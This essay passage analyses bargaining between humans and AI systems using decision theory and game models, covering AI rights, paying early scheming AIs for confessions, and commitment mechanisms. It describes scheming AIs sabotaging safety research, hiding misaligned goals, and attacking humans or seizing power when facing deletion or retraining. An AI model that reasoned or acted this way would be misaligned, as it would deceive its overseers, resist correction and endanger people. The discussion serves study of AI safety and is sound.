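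Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that had won could run simulations of its own, to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore such offers. If AIs win much more often than people do, they could run far more simulations. Matolcsi replied that the AIs would also have to outbid people, some of whom would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth. Soares doubted that the successful civilizations would have the resources for the scheme. He calculated that if success depended on 75 coin tosses all going the right way, the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the losers with everything they had. Matolcsi thought the odds were much better than that, and that the relevant odds were those of any civilization similar to ours.

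The scheme also has its own hold-up problem. Once people had survived, they would gain nothing by giving planets to simulated AIs, like the passenger once in town. Matolcsi feared that his future self would reason this way after a million safe years, and wanted to commit himself now. Dai replied that nothing people can do today would bind their descendants. If an AI doubted that those descendants would hand over the planets, it would have less reason to spare anyone.

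Even if the scheme worked, it would be closer to a ransom than to a return on investment. Matolcsi asks the AI to leave people alone on one planet, and the offer doesn't depend on how much they spent building the AI.

### Is it rational to pay?

Many philosophers think the passenger in town should keep the money. MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objected that the theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the basic constraint that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. Parfit distinguished the disposition from the act. If people do better by being trustworthy, self-interest gives them a reason to become trustworthy, but the theory of self-interest still counts the payment itself as irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar standard view, that people are sometimes better off being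 irrational. For example, a blackmailer will leave alone a victim who is known to refuse whatever the consequences.

The dispute is older than functional decision theory. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Gregory Kavka's puzzle about a billionaire who will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink, and if you know this at midnight you can't form the intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that a rational person would plan to drink the toxin and then drink it, a conclusion other philosophers find absurd.

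Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, argued that the newer theory handles counterexamples that defeat both of the older theories. In response to critics who imagine a world that punishes the theory's followers, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argues that this can be done to any theory, and that the newer theory wins on fair problems such as the hitchhiker. That problem seems fair because the driver cares only about whether she will get her money, not how the passenger reasons.

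In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Dai himself wrote that he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory. He still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew of, but he thought it had many open problems and that somebody might find a better one. He was even more opposed to building the theory into AIs, which might then keep it forever. Anthony DiGiovanni, who rejects the theory, argued that a passenger who has reached the cash machine is better off not paying, even though an earlier commitment to pay would have been useful.

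Which decision theory their AI follows matters more to the creators than which theory is right. Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the first AI to take over would use causal decision theory, and the language models in the hold-up games bargained as though past help gave them no reason to pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal agent should alter itself to stop using causal decision theory in future dilemmas, but keep using it in those already under way. An AI that expected its creators to decide next year whether to free it might therefore change itself so that it would repay them for freeing it, provided they could see the change. It would have no such reason to repay them for having built it.

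### A commitment that needs no court

An AI that reasons at the level of policies keeps its promises because of how it makes decisions, so nothing outside it has to enforce them. It keeps them in the last round of a relationship as readily as in the first. An agreement with it therefore doesn't unravel backward from a known final year, the way one between a foreign company and a government does. In principle, its commitment could survive the handover, when every outside enforcer has lost its power.

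The investor needs foresight instead. Unlike the parties in most models of incomplete contracts, the creators of an AI would not know the most important fact, which is what the AI will do once it is free. They would also have to act on what they learned. A company that could identify an AI that wouldn't repay, but launched it anyway to stay ahead of a rival, would have no better claim to repayment than a company that couldn't tell.

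*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of this sort of reasoning as cooperation with one's past self. That describes the hitchhiker well, because the person who pays in town is the one who asked for the ride. It also suits a young AI that asks for more freedom and later honors the request. It fits the original decision to build the AI less well, because at that point the AI had no past self that could have asked for anything.

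The argument also gives an AI a reason to repay only for decisions that its policy could have changed. Companies took some writers' work without asking, so those writers never had a chance to refuse. For them, a and b are equal and the ceiling is zero. The same is true for anyone who bought shares after the AI was beyond human control. But anyone who can refuse can also set conditions, so a government that could block the launch, and could tell which AIs would repay, might insist on a return for everyone, including people who had invested nothing.

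## When the AI is the party held up

Until the handover, humans hold the stronger position, and an AI that has already done something for them can be held up like the printer. The AI might develop a vaccine, admit that its goals differ from its developer's, or pass up a chance to escape. The developer can then keep the benefit, withhold what it promised in return, and retrain or delete the AI.

An AI that admits to unwanted goals is especially exposed to hold-up. The admission is a cooperative investment that shows the developer what to fix. It also lowers the AI's disagreement payoff, since a developer that knows about the goals can remove them. In the simple model, the AI's share, s, is then close to zero, so an AI that foresees this will keep quiet. It might even try to seize power. If it expects to be deleted whatever it does, it loses nothing by trying and failing, so even a small chance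 of success may be worth taking.

### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) that the law makes this danger worse. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer may break any bargain with it and take whatever it earns. The developer also has a commercial reason to get rid of it, because an AI whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement with 80 percent overlap.

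In one model, humans and AIs are two players who can each attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when each could have had 3,000. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit better. They mean the model to cover AIs of moderate power, which could do humans great harm but might lose a fight. Legal penalties wouldn't deter such an AI, because it already expects the worst that humans can do to it.

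A right not to be deleted can solve this only if attacking a peaceful opponent yields enough. Suppose it yields 5,000, and the law forces humans who exploit an AI to leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500. The AI would rather obey and get 1,500 than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. But if attacking a peaceful opponent yields only 3,999, the arrangement fails. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. They would do better to ignore the AI, and an AI that humans ignore will attack.

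Even where the payoffs make this right workable, everything the AI gains from it comes out of the humans' share, so they always have a reason to take it back. An AI that expects them to do so faces the same game as it did without the right.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs some of the rights that corporations have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A court can enforce a contract to supply computing time in exchange for a vaccine, though a contract not to attack would be useless because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. The AI needs property rights so that nobody can confiscate its payment, and the right to sue so that humans can't dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. As a warning, they cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of the merchants it prosecuted. Foreign merchants became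 reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover a loan from someone in prison.

In the model, every trade earns each side 3, and an attack ends trading for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000, the most an attack could bring. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But no number of trades is enough for a party that is too impatient. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ now measures patience from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Parties that trade every day meet this condition if they value next year's payoffs at about 80 percent of today's, but parties that trade once a month would have to value them at more than 99 percent.

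Trade doesn't guarantee peace even when it is worth more than an attack, because an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking too. Suppose lasting trade is worth C to the AI, which thinks that humans will cooperate with probability p. It should cooperate if

pC > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

or p > 1,000/(C − 4,000). If trade is worth 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9 percent sure of humans. If trade is worth 6,000, it has to be only 50 percent sure, and at 14,000 only 10 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still simply make AIs work for them. Giving up a real advantage is more convincing than a promise.

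There also can't be a known last trade, as with the foreign investor and the host government. Salib and Goldstein think human work might stay valuable for a long time, depending on what the AI is short of. An AI short of chips could gain by paying people to look after its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. An AI short of energy would rather take the power plants and let people starve, and Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights for AIs would then do nothing for human safety. A handover that both sides expect would have much the same effect as a known last trade.

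### Rights that make the AI stronger

An AI that can earn money can also buy chips, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference if an AI is weak enough for humans to control or so overwhelmingly strong that it can win regardless. In their model, an AI of moderate power would attack immediately if it had no rights, so the worst that rights can do is delay the conflict.

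They admit that the delay could be disastrous if the AI used its earnings to become unbeatable. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep secrets from regulators, and would set penalties according to how much power an AI could gain from a violation. Humans could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would harm the AI more than it harmed humans.

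This reply relies heavily on assuming that an AI without rights would attack. If humans could have restrained it by other means, giving it rights would weaken their position without benefiting them.

Rights might also give humans a reason to attack first. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 percent from fighting. If rights would eventually raise the AI's chance of winning to 90 percent, the AI could then expect 72 percent from a war and humans 8 percent, so bargaining would get humans between 8 and 28 percent. Humans who foresaw this would do better to fight now, while they could still expect 40 percent.

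Trade can remove this temptation by making everyone richer, but total resources would have to grow by 43 percent if humans got the best terms in that range, and fivefold if they got the worst. Salib and Goldstein know of this danger, which political scientists call the Thucydides Trap, and think mutually beneficial trade avoids it. That seems right only if wealth grows fast enough to make up for the shift in power.

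### Paying an AI that is too weak to take over

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has published a more modest plan, in which humans compensate an AI for specific help. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025), concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its opening story, set in 2028, such an AI quietly sabotages safety research. Nine months later the developer deploys a more capable successor, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. The first AI may have gained nothing from the takeover, since its successor probably had different goals. The developer could have offered it something in return for demonstrating its own misalignment, reporting security flaws and stopping the sabotage.

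An AI with such poor prospects might accept a small offer. Suppose it wants only as many resources as possible and has a 1 percent chance of taking everything. It should accept any share above 1 percent from people who are certain to keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that they will, it needs an offer of more than 4 percent. If it had the same doubts but a 30 percent chance of taking everything, no offer would be enough, because even a promise of everything would be worth only 25 percent to it. An AI with modest wants would settle for much less, and might still do so when it was more powerful.

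Under the plan, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until the world was stable and investigators with better tools could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. They would need stored copies of the AI and records of what it did. Waiting wouldn't suit an impatient AI, but it would give a patient one a reason to want humans to stay in control, since an AI that took over might not honor the debt.

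Negotiating is riskier for the AI than for the developer, because the developer learns from whatever the AI reveals, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. Stastny and colleagues think the developer should promise to compensate the AI for this risk. Other copies of the AI also have to know about the deal, so Stastny and colleagues suggest training the AI on documents that describe it.

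### Making humans keep their side

AIs can't enforce a contract in court today. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which grew out of a discussion with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, suggests using human intermediaries. The developer signs contracts with several people the AI trusts, agreeing to pay them if the AI behaves as specified. These people publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer, and they can sue if the developer doesn't pay.

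But no court would enforce the intermediaries' promise to spend the money as the AI wishes. The intermediaries could therefore hold up the AI in place of the developer, though the AI can spread its risk among several people in different countries. In the discussion that followed, the proposer expected most of the credibility to come from particular people's habit of keeping promises rather than from the legal mechanism.

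The AI would also have to believe that the contracts existed. Developers control what an AI reads and remembers, and they often test AIs in invented situations, so a real offer may look like another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, proposes that developers never fake an offer of a deal. They would also choose a phrase that they use only in honest messages, and block outside users from sending it to the AI. If an AI helped them and ended up worse off, especially because they had deceived it, they would compensate it later. Public debate about these commitments would end up in the training data of later AIs, and there would be so much of it that a developer would find it hard to forge. But Finnveden doesn't expect compensation to work for every AI, because no company could adequately compensate one that gave up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world.

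Whether an AI can recognize a forgery also depends on how much freedom it has. A developer that filters and edits everything the AI reads can easily invent an email from a well-known researcher. The developer would find it much harder to fake a video call with that researcher for an AI that can explore the internet, but that AI is also much harder to monitor.

Even a genuine contract might not protect the AI. A judge might not side with an AI's representatives in a new kind of case, and a government might confiscate the money or forbid the deal. The AI could avoid some of this risk by insisting on something it can use immediately, such as computing time, which nobody can take back once it has been used. But humans would then have to provide it right away, possibly before they know whether the AI has kept its side of the deal.

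### When there is too little to gain

Trust would not be enough if the two sides had little to offer each other. A developer with complete control over an AI has no need to compensate it, and an AI that is likely to win a conflict may want more than anyone can offer. If AI improves quickly, there might be very little time between those two stages. A company also can't promise a share of the distant future, because it has no right to give that away. And if an AI wanted something very easy to provide, decent people might think they should give it unconditionally, which would leave them nothing to bargain with.

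Paying for confessions could even encourage the behavior they reveal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of offering an AI $5,000 for every piece of evidence of past scheming. The AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. In the same article, Salib points out that a deal can be bad for the AI even if humans pay. Once it has confessed, its developer may modify it or refuse to deploy it, so the price has to cover what it would lose.

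### What researchers have paid so far

People have kept at least one promise of this kind. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters. In one version, an objection could earn up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. This suggests that having a way to object can affect a model's behavior, but not that payment does.

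Finnveden thought the donation set a good precedent, though the experimenters had also given Claude false information about how Anthropic trained it. He was more critical of an earlier experiment on deceptive models, in which a model confessed and the experimenters did not follow through.

In October 2026 Anthropic banned "cruel" behavior toward Claude, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026). This ban is less like payment for work than like the basic protections that Salib and Goldstein consider too weak. And $4,000 is weak evidence of whether a company would pay if it owed an AI billions.

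### Hold-up in both directions

A developer that can read an AI's thoughts, edit its memory and delete it can catch a dangerous AI, but the same powers let the developer take a cooperative AI's help and give nothing back. An AI that nobody could retrain or delete would be safe from a dishonest developer, but people could not correct it if its goals turned out to be dangerous.

The two investors from the section on ownership can illustrate the loss. Suppose human investment creates value of 20√i, the AI's contribution creates 40√i, and the two sides share the total, with humans getting a larger share the more control they have.

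| Human share | Humans' net gain | AI's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 75% | 206 | 63 | 269 |
| 50% | 225 | 150 | 375 |
| 25% | 156 | 263 | 419 |
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 400 |

If humans can take everything, the AI contributes nothing and humans gain only 100. They would gain more than twice as much by leaving the AI half, but only if the AI believes they won't take all 500 after it contributes. The AI has the same problem if it becomes the stronger side.

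In practice, humans may not be able to adjust their control over an AI in such small steps. If they give up enough of it to reach the handover, they can't take any of it back, whereas a developer that has been too strict can usually relax its rules later. Giving trustees or other people power over the developer therefore seems a safer way to protect an AI than giving power to the AI. Trustees can make a company pay without making the AI harder to shut down. But they can't protect the AI from a government or a later generation that decides to keep the money, so a cautious AI would still discount the offer.

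If humans keep their promises before the handover, later AIs could have a reason to keep theirs. A record of payment makes the next offer more believable, so an AI has more to lose by cheating. Stastny and colleagues recommend paying an AI at once whenever it can immediately show that it has improved its behavior, partly to build such a record.

After the handover, the AI no longer needs anyone's offers, and whatever humans paid earlier AIs is a sunk cost, like the cost of building them. Even a policy-level reasoner would have no reason to reciprocate if people would have kept their promises either way. A history of honest dealing might still shape later AIs' values, because they would train on accounts of it. But the buyer agents in the hold-up games had presumably trained on a great deal of writing about fair dealing and still offered almost nothing.

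The help that early AIs give in return for payment may matter more than the example humans set by paying them. If one of these AIs admits to sabotaging safety research, its developer can repair the damage and delay the successor. The AI that humans eventually hand control to may then not need a reason to repay anyone.
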